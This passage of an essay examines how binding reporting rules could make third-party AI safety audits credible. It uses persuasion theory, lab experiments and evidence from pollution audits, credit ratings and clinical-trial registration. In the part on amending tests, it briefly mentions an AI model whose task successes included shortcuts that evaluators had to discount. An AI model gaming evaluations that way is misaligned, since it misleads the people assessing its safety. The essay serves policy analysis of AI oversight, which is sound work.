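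The first example is a used-car seller. Of every 100 cars, 30 are good and 70 are bad, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller promises to pass all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones. Buyers can verify that 60 cars out of 100 pass, but not which ones. Selling any car is worth 2 to the seller, keeping a good one is worth 1, and keeping a bad one is worth nothing. If buyers believed the promise, the seller would do better to fail the 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones, because it would sell just as many cars and keep the good ones, and the pass rate would still be 60%. Buyers can work this out, so they don't buy anything, and no other informative rule does any better.

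The same rule works if we replace the car seller with a school that grades students, 30% of whom are able. Employers hire only students who are at least 50% likely to be able. The school gets a payoff of 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weak one. Placing a weak student in place of an able one would lower its payoff, so employers can trust the grades without seeing how the school arrived at them.

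A developer that cares only about the sale falls between the school and the car seller. It gains nothing by passing an unsafe model in place of a safe one, because it sells the same number either way. Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible for such a sender. A developer that expects to suffer from accidents after an unsafe launch is more like the school. One that would rather keep its best models for its own use is like the car seller, and publishing its pass rate would not make its reports more informative.

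The bigger problem for AI audits is that there are few cases. Lin and Liu's result describes a very large population, which samples approach only as they grow. A developer might release three major models a year. If it follows the rule that passes 75% of models, all three will pass 42% of the time, so three passes in a row are weak evidence that it has abandoned the rule and is passing everything. Ten models would all pass only 6% of the time. An auditor that published its verdicts for all developers together would accumulate enough cases sooner, but readers would learn about the auditor's habits rather than any one developer's.

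Readers also can't learn from a pass rate whether the verdicts were right. *Persuasion for the long run* considers a sender whose only reason to be honest is its public record of accuracy. If readers see every past success and failure, they often have to punish the sender along the way, which causes a loss even when they can judge its accuracy perfectly. If they see only coarse summary statistics, the record can replace a binding promise without that loss and support any outcome that the sender prefers to ordinary cheap talk, including the one it would choose with full commitment. Auditors with a long record could benefit from this, but somebody has to find out whether the models they passed turned out to be safe.

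### Extra tests behind the scenes

A developer can also keep its promise about one test while secretly running others. Suppose it announces the test that catches 62.5% of unsafe models, and the hospital plans to buy after a pass. If the model fails, the developer runs the same test again and publishes only the second result. An unsafe model then passes 61% of the time, and a hospital that suspects this will be only 71% confident that a model that passes is safe, so it won't buy.

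Secret retesting need not make a report less informative if everyone knows how many times the developer will test. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who runs several copies of a test and discloses only the best result can sometimes do as well as one with full commitment. In the hospital's case, a developer that everyone expects to test twice can choose a stricter test that an unsafe model passes 21% of the time. An unsafe model then has a 37.5% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, the same as before.

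*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one experiment and can then run more in private, up to a limit only it knows. If readers are uncertain enough about that limit, and the sender would gain by rerunning its best experiment, the sender can't do as well as it would have under full commitment. So besides covering the announced test, a reporting protocol should require the auditor to report how many times anyone ran it, including the developer's own staff before the audit began.

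Several 2026 papers model AI audits as games, though they mostly address related questions. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), an auditor first commits to which harm statistics it will follow up and how much noise it will add to each to protect privacy. The developer sees these choices and concentrates its safety work on the harms the audit measures most closely, so the remaining harm collects where the audit detects least. Publishing the exact list of tests in advance could have the same effect, which is a reason to fix the rule for reporting results without revealing every test. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies audits of whether companies have deleted data from their models, and compares announcing the intensity of inspections beforehand with keeping it private. An auditor that announces the intensity can anticipate and influence the company's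 response, so it chooses a different intensity than one that does not.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closer to the question of promises. It proposes a simulation in which a developer commits to a future level of spending on safety and a regulator later checks, with a penalty for breaking the promise. The developer could promise too much, promise too little or commit credibly. The paper offers this as a case its simulation could host, not as one it has worked through. (Readers may also come across *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which applies Bayesian persuasion to AI, but with the AI system itself as the sender and its user as the receiver.)

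### How people behave when they can commit

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested much of this theory in the laboratory. They paired 384 New York University undergraduates as senders and receivers. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

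Before seeing the ball, the sender chose a public plan that set how often to send each message for each colour. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan. The computer used the public plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group, and the secret revision otherwise. Senders could send any message in half of the groups, but could only name the true colour or send a blank message in the other half. That made six treatments. Each student took part in one, playing 25 paid rounds with changing partners. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, after the students had had time to learn.

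The theory predicts that commitment will increase the information receivers get when they can't check the message, for the same reason that it produces sales in the hospital example. When they can check it, commitment should reduce that information, because a committed sender can prevent unravelling by promising to stay silent about good news as well as bad.

Suppose the hospital's audit results are checkable and everyone knows there was an audit. With no commitment, unravelling reveals every result, and the hospital's average gain is 0.6. Now suppose the developer commits to publish nothing about safe models and to publish the failures of 62.5% of unsafe ones. When the developer publishes nothing, the hospital is 80% confident that the model is safe, so it buys, and its average gain falls to zero. By the formula that Fréchette and colleagues derive, this works only if the developer's commitment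 holds at least 73% of the time, and with a weaker commitment every result is still disclosed.

The researchers measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make after the sender's message. A correlation of 0 means the message was useless, and 1 means it revealed the colour.

| Chance that the public plan applied | Checkable: predicted | Checkable: observed | Uncheckable: predicted | Uncheckable: observed |
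|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Both predictions got the direction right. When messages could not be checked, information rose from zero to 0.34 as commitment became complete. When messages could be checked, it fell, but only from 0.90 to 0.77, about a quarter of the predicted drop. Receivers paid close attention to the public plan when it was certain to apply and largely ignored it when it applied 20% of the time.

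In the groups with an 80% chance, the secret revisions show how strongly senders wanted to get out of their promises. With uncheckable messages, average informativeness fell from 0.43 in the public plans to 0.02 in the secret revisions. With checkable messages, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because a sender holding a red ball had a strong incentive to prove it.

At full commitment, checkable messages carried more than twice as much information as uncheckable ones, though in theory checkability shouldn't matter. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which senders behave as if the public plan didn't bind them at all. About 30% of the observed strategies with uncheckable messages, and 33% with checkable ones, fit this pattern. These senders said "red" every time when they could lie, which gave receivers no information, and revealed every red ball when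 they couldn't. The experiment can't show whether they misunderstood the commitment or misjudged the receivers.

A company with lawyers and economists might not make the same mistake, and then the theory's less encouraging numbers for checkable evidence would be a better guide. Another result probably carries over more easily. Real receivers became more willing to guess red as the evidence for it improved, rather than switching from blue at exactly 50% confidence. Given this behavior, the most profitable plan for a sender was more informative than the theoretical one, at 0.60 instead of 0.50 with uncheckable messages and 0.75 with checkable ones. A developer whose customers behave this way would do well to write a stricter rule than the 37.5% in the example.

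### What redaction does to the value of a promise

Redaction can leave the public unable to check an audit report's conclusion. A complete report might include the prompts, the model's answers and the scoring method, so that other experts could look for mistakes. The public version may contain only the conclusion that the model doesn't give meaningful help to someone building a weapon.

The experiment suggests how much information is lost when readers can't check a report. When the public plan applied only 20% of the time, the information conveyed was 0.90 with checkable messages and zero with uncheckable ones. When the plan always applied, the figures were 0.77 and 0.34. Losing the ability to check reduced the information in both cases, but eliminated it only when the plan was unreliable. The students sent messages about coloured balls and redacted nothing, so applying these results to redacted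 audits is an inference. If audits work similarly, a developer that wants heavy redactions should have to accept a firmer reporting rule in return, while a report that readers can check in full can have a much weaker rule.

This would put the strictest rules in areas such as biological weapons, where the case for redaction is also strongest. The loss in real audits is probably smaller than the experiment suggests, since auditors have reputations to lose, while the students risked nothing by sending a false colour. Partial redaction also leaves readers some evidence to check. But if the developer chooses which parts to remove, the remaining evidence may be the most favourable.

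## Can a binding duty to disclose make things worse?

A developer that must publish whatever a test finds may decide not to run the test, or may turn away auditors who insist on publishing. Either way, a strict reporting rule can leave readers with less information than they would have had without it. Even when an audit goes ahead, publishing everything could help attackers, and the rule may call for the wrong tests within months of being written.

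### The incentive not to look

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found, paradoxically, that mandatory disclosure is the only condition under which a seller will fail to test its products and reveal what it learns.

Suppose that safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and that a test costs 0.05. The developer earns an amount equal to the score readers expect its model to have. Before the test, the developer knows no more than readers do, so everyone expects a score of 0.5.

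Under a duty to disclose, readers assume that a silent developer ran no test, so they still expect 0.5. A developer that tests must pay 0.05 for the test and publish its score, which is also 0.5 on average. It earns 0.45 on average by testing and 0.5 by not testing, so no developer tests.

Without the duty, a developer can test and keep quiet about a bad score. If readers expect 0.5 from silent developers, it publishes any score above 0.5 and otherwise says nothing. That earns it 0.625 on average, or 0.575 after the cost of the test, which is more than the 0.5 it gets by not testing, so developers start testing. As more of them test, readers expect lower scores from silent developers, and the gain from testing grows. Eventually they all test, and unravelling leads them to publish every score.

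Developers as a group would prefer the duty, since they earn 0.5 with it and 0.45 without it. Their support for a disclosure rule that requires no testing is therefore weak evidence that they want readers to know more.

If the rule requires the test as well as disclosure, developers can no longer choose not to test. The table shows the share of developers whose scores readers learn under each rule. It also includes a case in which only half of developers can get a test, and one in which every reader naively assumes that a developer that discloses nothing has an average score.

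| Rule | Everyone can test, sceptical readers | Only half can test, sceptical readers | Everyone can test, naive readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 100% | 29% | 50% |
| Duty to disclose only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Duty to test if possible, and to disclose | 100% | 50% | 100% |

So the argument against a duty to disclose applies mostly when that duty is imposed alone. The voluntary system matches the combined duty only in the first column, where everyone can test and readers punish silence.

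Dahm and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about drug trials. In their model, if doctors are sophisticated enough, the best policy is a voluntary results database with no compulsory registry of trials. Doctors then treat a missing result as a negative one, which gives companies a strong incentive to run trials. A compulsory registry weakens that incentive because a company can use it to show that it had no trial to report. If doctors can't draw these inferences, the model gives no clear answer. Announcing AI audits in advance could have the same drawback, because people would assume that a developer with no announced audit was untested, rather than suspect it of hiding a bad result.

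The zeros in the table also depend on developers being able to sell untested models. The hospital in the earlier example was 60% confident that a model was safe and needed 80% to buy. The developer can't make that sale without a test, so it will test even under a duty to disclose, provided the test costs less than 60% of the sale's value. A hospital that starts out 90% confident would buy the model untested, so a test can't help the developer make the sale. If the developer has to publish the result, testing will lose it the sale 10% of the time. The duty is therefore most likely to discourage testing by developers whose customers already trust them.

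Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled a less extreme case. Firms can adjust their prices to what they learn, so a test still has some value to them under a duty to disclose. If demand is linear, that value is half the test's value to society. Firms test less under the duty, but some still test. Which rule is better for society depends on whether the benefit of the extra good news from more testing under voluntary disclosure outweighs the harm from the bad news that firms hide.

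More testing isn't always better, either. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. If nobody in the example would act differently after learning a score, each developer that tests wastes 0.05. For AI models that could cause serious harm, too little testing seems a bigger worry than too much.

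Shavell assumed that the seller starts out knowing no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) dropped that assumption in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. They imagine a homeowner who suspects there is water beneath her house and could hire a surveyor to find out. If she must show buyers the survey, she may not order one, so that buyers can't distinguish her house from better ones that nobody has surveyed. This is a problem for AI because a duty to disclose would most discourage testing by the developers with the most reason to suspect their models. Voluntary disclosure encourages the homeowner to order a survey, but she won't pass on bad news that the buyer could have used to make repairs.

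Bar-Gill and Porat suggest a compromise in which the seller must disclose, but only after the sale. This gives her more reason to investigate than a duty to disclose beforehand, and the buyer still learns of any problems. An AI developer might similarly accept publication of audit findings a fixed number of weeks after launch. The compromise would probably do less to encourage testing in the AI case, because many customers pay by the month and can leave once the findings are published. It would also expose users to the risk until then.

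Drug companies slowed down when disclosure rules became stricter. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues studied a 2017 US Food and Drug Administration rule that expanded the reporting of trial results. The share of mid-stage (Phase 2) trials that reported within two years rose from 68% to 78%, and among unsuccessful trials it rose from 60% to 75%. But the median trial length also rose, from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of early-stage trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. The researchers think that companies were waiting to learn from their rivals' results. Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out other causes, but companies held back most when many related trials had finished and not yet reported, a pattern that appeared only after the rule took effect.

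Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate testing, but in practice it can't. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't require tests for a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last. A developer could likewise meet a testing requirement with a shallow test. A contract with an auditor can be more specific, because the two sides agree on the tests and the reporting rule together. Once a developer has signed, it can't avoid the findings by not testing.

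Requiring a developer to report every earlier test run it did on its own would expose secret retesting, but it could also discourage its staff from looking for problems. A narrower rule could cover only runs of the agreed test and close copies of it. Exploratory work would stay private, and the developer would have less reason to avoid it.

Liability could also restore the incentive to test. Polinsky and Shavell show that if firms must compensate customers for all harm, regardless of fault, customers no longer need to know the risk, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. Firms still want to know the risk because it affects what they should charge. They may even want to publish bad results if doing so would lead customers to take precautions. This works only if the people harmed can collect compensation, which is doubtful for the largest AI risks.

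### Developers that refuse

A developer that can refuse an audit will accept only terms that leave it at least as well off as refusing. It may accept full disclosure if its customers won't buy without an audit, but if they would buy anyway, it will turn down any audit that might lead to a published failure. Strict terms could therefore lead to fewer audits, and the developers that refuse may be the ones that most need auditing.

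Suppose an auditor approaches ten developers. Under lax terms, all ten accept, and half of the serious problems the auditor finds become public. Under strict terms, all the problems found become public, but only six developers accept. If each developer has one serious problem, the public learns of six under strict terms and five under lax terms. If the four developers that refuse strict terms have two problems each, the public still learns of six under strict terms but learns of seven under lax terms.

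This count understates the value of strict terms, because readers of a favourable report under lax terms can't tell whether the auditor found nothing or had to leave something out. *Test Design* also gives a reason not to judge an auditing system by how many audits it produces. The paper finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A planner could raise the standard for a pass, which would make the market better informed and reduce wasteful spending on tests. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard, but to maximise its revenue, and fewer sellers get tested.

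An auditor with competitors has less power to insist on disclosure. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research showing that sellers shop around when there are several certifiers, especially when outsiders can't see who applied where. If sellers then disclose only the ratings they like, readers get a biased picture even when every certifier is unbiased. Selective disclosure is easier when the audit itself is secret. Bar-Gill and Porat cite work on rating agencies whose contracts let a client hide both its rating and the fact that it bought one.

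The best reply is to make refusals public. Auditors could publish one set of standard terms, offer it to every major developer, and announce who accepted. Readers could then learn something from a refusal, which they can't do when invitations are secret, and a developer with a good model would have a reason to accept. Some developers would have innocent reasons to refuse, such as security or a shortage of staff, so readers couldn't treat every refusal as an admission of a problem.

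Auditors can also test some models without permission. In a list that appears alongside *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR marks three of its 2025 evaluations, all of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, as having had no company involvement. A developer gains less by refusing an audit if the auditor can publish a report anyway. But the auditor can do this only once the model is publicly available, and gets no internal documents. A law requiring audits would go further by removing the option to refuse.

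### Findings that help attackers or rivals

Some findings are dangerous to publish, because a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards can help people misuse the model as well as fix it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends transparency by default but lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous content (such as questions and answers about making weapons), insights from adversarial testing that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models.

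The last of these protects the auditor's tests more than the developer's secrets. If a model has trained on the questions, its score is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. The Canadian institute warns that developers could also use published questions to generate similar training data, so withholding a few questions isn't enough. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that auditors as well as developers have information to protect, and finds that current methods protect auditors particularly badly.

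Harm to the developer is a weaker reason for secrecy. A rival that reads about a failed safeguard may avoid repeating the mistake, which reduces the first developer's lead but helps the public. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* lists drawbacks of keeping safety research private, including duplicated work and models that are less safe because their developers don't know a competitor's technique. Secrecy is easier to justify for a detailed account of how a developer produced a dangerous capability, because the account could help a rival reproduce the capability.

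Tiered reporting deals with most of this problem. The developer and a regulator get the full report, and the public gets a summary. The Canadian institute recommends much the same division: developers get detailed findings, trusted bodies such as governments get sensitive material under controls, and everyone else gets a safer version. An evaluator that can't publish a dataset can still describe how it built and checked the data, and perhaps give harmless made-up examples. The institute recommends that every report include, at a minimum, the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. An auditor could usually publish all of that without helping an attacker.

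But the institute leaves evaluators to make "deliberate and thoughtful decisions" about what to withhold. If they decide after seeing the results, a developer can press them to move an embarrassing finding into the confidential version. A binding protocol would define in advance the categories of information to withhold, based on the harm that publication would do. For example, it could let the auditor withhold the prompts that defeated a safeguard, but require it to publish that the safeguard failed and how serious the failure was. If even that would prompt attackers to look for the weakness, the protocol could delay publication for a fixed period so that the developer can repair the safeguard.

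The duty to send the regulator a copy of the audit report has to be binding too. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing government agencies about new capabilities or preliminary test findings, in exchanges that may be informal and shaped by mutual agreement. Such briefings can be useful, but an agency that hears only what the developer chooses to share can't tell whether the public summary is fair. An agency that gets the full report directly from the auditor can check the summary against it. The public still has to trust the agency, which is a real drawback of tiering, but a smaller one than having to trust the company that sells the model.

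### Rules that outlast their tests

A protocol that names particular tests may bind an auditor to bad ones. A test chosen a year in advance might be too easy for the next model, or miss the risk that matters most by then. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls the science of evaluation a fast-moving field. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes has only just completed its first guidance document, and that members still have to agree on further practices, particularly for AI agents.

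Fixed measures also encourage gaming. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that may have encouraged providers to avoid the sickest patients. Avoiding these patients improves the published figures without improving care. A developer that knows the exact tests is similarly tempted to raise its scores without improving the model.

But an auditor that can change the tests at any time could do so because it dislikes the results. A sensible protocol would fix the procedure and leave the choice of tests open. It could commit the auditor to a question (such as whether the model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help), a way of choosing the tests, a rule for checking the model's apparent successes, and a publication date. The network's members agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they begin. This is easier to settle early than the exact test.

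The auditor could then amend the tests, as long as it recorded the date and reason for each change and published that record with the report. Changes made before any results come in need little more than that. If the auditor changes a rule after seeing results, it should also publish the outcome under both the old rule and the new one. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.4 show why auditors need the freedom to make changes. A rigid rule might have committed METR to the 13-hour estimate, which was obtained by counting shortcuts as successes. With both figures and the reason for the change, readers can judge whether 6 hours is the better estimate.

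The duty to publish a main conclusion, the deadline, and the list of people who can approve changes should stay fixed until the audit is over. If the auditor and developer can agree in May to postpone publication indefinitely, a careful log of the change won't help the hospital that bought the model in April.

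## Have binding reporting rules worked in other fields?

Pollution control, medical research, psychology and finance have all used rules meant to stop people from deciding what to report after seeing the results. The rules worked best where the audited company couldn't choose its auditor and someone checked the auditor's work, or where a journal agreed to publish a study before anyone knew the result. Companies, universities and government agencies widely ignored reporting duties that nobody enforced.

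### Auditors that a factory can't choose or pay

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit from an auditor they hire and pay. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a factory that filed no audit. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

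Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They followed 473 factories for two years and left about half under the old system. For the others, they picked each factory's auditor at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

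Near the end of the trial, the engineers also visited a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they looked suspicious.

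Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms signing up.

Factories in both groups had the same duty to report, so the trial tests what makes a reporting rule credible rather than the effect of having one. The published averages allow a rough estimate of credibility, defined earlier as the chance that a report follows the announced rule. The estimate assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

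| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported (credibility) | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

The hospital in the earlier example needed a credibility of at least 0.625 for a favourable report to be useful. Credibility is well below that level under the old system and well above it under the new one.

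The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new arrangement. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders. More truthful reports changed behaviour where somebody was prepared to act on them. (The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.)

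The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible for it at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The new arrangement did not clearly reduce refusals either. Between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group filed no audit in each year, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

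### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The company that issues a bond often pays for the rating and, like the sellers described earlier, can shop around. This can mislead investors who don't know how many ratings the company got, even if every agency is honest.

Suppose a bond's true score is 0.5, and each agency's estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. A company that gets one rating and publishes it will show 0.5 on average. If it gets two and publishes the better one, it will show 0.6 three-quarters of the time, for an average of 0.55. If it publishes the best of three, the average is 0.575.

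Credit rating agencies may also be biased. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Since both agencies rated the same companies, the gap can't simply reflect different borrowers. The agencies may have used different methods, but it's less obvious why that would matter more when more business was at stake. The study tests whether an auditor's reporting depends on who pays it, but unlike the Gujarat trial, it couldn't assign the payment arrangements at random.

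Another 2011 study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams within a single rating agency. A business-oriented team issued ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by bundles of loans), and an internal surveillance team monitored them. The surveillance team's judgments were more accurate, and differences between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. An AI auditor could reasonably conclude that the people who negotiate access with a developer shouldn't have the final say on the report.

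Reforms to credit ratings and company audits have mostly not changed how raters and auditors are chosen. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This makes it less costly for an agency to give an unfavorable rating, but the issuer can still choose a different agency next time.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the financial auditors of US public companies under a nonprofit oversight body, which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Some proposals for overseeing AI auditors follow the same model. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted Congress to require companies to change auditors regularly, but it didn't. The act therefore gave auditors a reason to fear an outside investigation but left them with a reason to please the client. More than a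 decade later, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Inspection may still help when the client continues to choose and pay the auditor. In the Gujarat trial, after engineers rechecked an audit firm's work at a factory under the old system, the firm tended to report more accurately for other such factories soon afterwards, probably because it had realised that someone might check those too. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a single season of visits.

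### Fixing the question before the results

A medical trial can measure dozens of things, and researchers who choose the headline result after seeing the data will often find a good one. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, it has a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten unrelated measures.

Trial registration is meant to prevent this. Researchers enter their main outcome in a public, dated registry before the trial begins, so readers can see if they later report a different one. Registration doesn't by itself prevent or punish such changes.

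*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones.

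Researchers eventually publish nearly all trials of this size, so the drop in the success rate probably doesn't reflect a change in which trials get published. A change in which outcomes researchers emphasise would fit the data better. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Without registration, researchers might have presented those benefits as the main finding, which would have kept the reported success rate close to its level before 2000.

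Kaplan and Irvin say their study design can't show that registration caused the fall. Many other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The trials also measured different outcomes. About half of the earlier ones used measures such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug may improve without saving lives, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. The change in outcomes doesn't explain the whole drop, because among the trials in their list that counted such events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit and only 1 of the 21 later ones did.

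Psychology journals have tried a stronger commitment called a Registered Report. Reviewers judge the question and method, and the journal decides whether to publish, before the results are known. The researcher has less reason to look for a flattering result, and the journal can't reject a study because its results are disappointing. This is the closest arrangement in this section to a developer giving up its right to approve the report before an audit begins.

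*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

If the two groups were testing equally plausible hypotheses, about 44% of all studies would really have come out positive. There would then be about 122 negative results for every 96 positive ones, but only 4 of those 122 appear in the ordinary papers. If selective publication explained the whole gap, researchers and journals would have to be leaving out 97% of negative results. That seems too high, so something else probably contributes, such as flexible analysis that turns negative results into positive ones. Researchers may also choose the Registered Report format when they doubt a hypothesis, in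 which case some of the gap would not be due to commitment.

*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers, and again found that the Registered Reports supported fewer hypotheses. Matching makes the groups more alike, but researchers still chose which format to use, and O'Mahony says further research is needed to establish cause.

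### When nobody enforces the rule

Even prestigious medical journals often don't check trials against their registered outcomes. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the outcomes reported in every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with those the researchers had specified beforehand. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to disclose any changes to their outcomes.

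Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had discrepancies that broke the standard. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. Two of the five journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, each rejected every letter it received.

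Goldacre and colleagues didn't try to judge the researchers' motives or whether the changes would harm patients, and their sample of five journals over six weeks can't represent all of medicine. But the study is a good test of whether researchers stick to plans that are public, because anyone could have noticed a departure from them. Checking each trial took the team one to seven hours, though, and the journals had little to gain from admitting that they had missed something.

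Penalties don't solve this problem if nobody applies them. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post results in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the data for the main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 specified which trials the law covers and let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results.

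*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined all 4,209 trials that the researchers could identify as legally required to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of the trials on time and for 64% overall, including late reports. The on-time share had stopped improving more than a year earlier. The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record that it had collected any. An FDA official told them the agency hoped for voluntary compliance.

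Some of this looks like disorganisation rather than concealment. Sponsors with many trials reported far more often than those with few, and companies were more likely than universities to report on time. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with only 31% reported on time. But once a trial was overdue, a company's results were more likely than other sponsors' to remain unreported, as one would expect if companies miss fewer deadlines by accident and more on purpose.

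The study counted only results in the registry, and some of the missing results appeared elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) covered 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted results in the registry for 46% of them but had published journal articles on 69%. A journal article partly makes up for missing registry results, but the COMPare project found that it may not report the outcomes the researchers originally chose.

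The law probably had some effect even without fines. Cunningham and colleagues found that after the 2017 rule, drug companies reported more of their mid-stage trials within two years. Trials that the law didn't cover offer a rough comparison. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021) found that about 90% of the universities' due trials had no results in the US registry, and the law required results for only four of those. DeVito and colleagues found that 36% of the trials the law covered were missing results. The law can't explain the whole difference, because British universities have less reason to use an American registry.

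Enforcement has recently picked up a little, nineteen years after Congress passed the US law. On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers after finding no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law probably covers (BioSpace, *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, 2026). These letters were reminders about more than 3,000 trials, not formal notices (National Law Review, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). In October the agency sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency has also begun to enforce publication (GMJ News, *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*, 2026).

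### What carries over to AI audits

Random assignment would be hard to copy in full for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. AI has only a few established auditors, and one that specialises in biological risk can't easily replace one that studies deception. An outside body could still choose between two or three qualified teams, which would stop a developer from dropping an auditor because it disliked the last report. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn about its client. This seems right for AI, since a new team may need weeks to understand a developer's systems.

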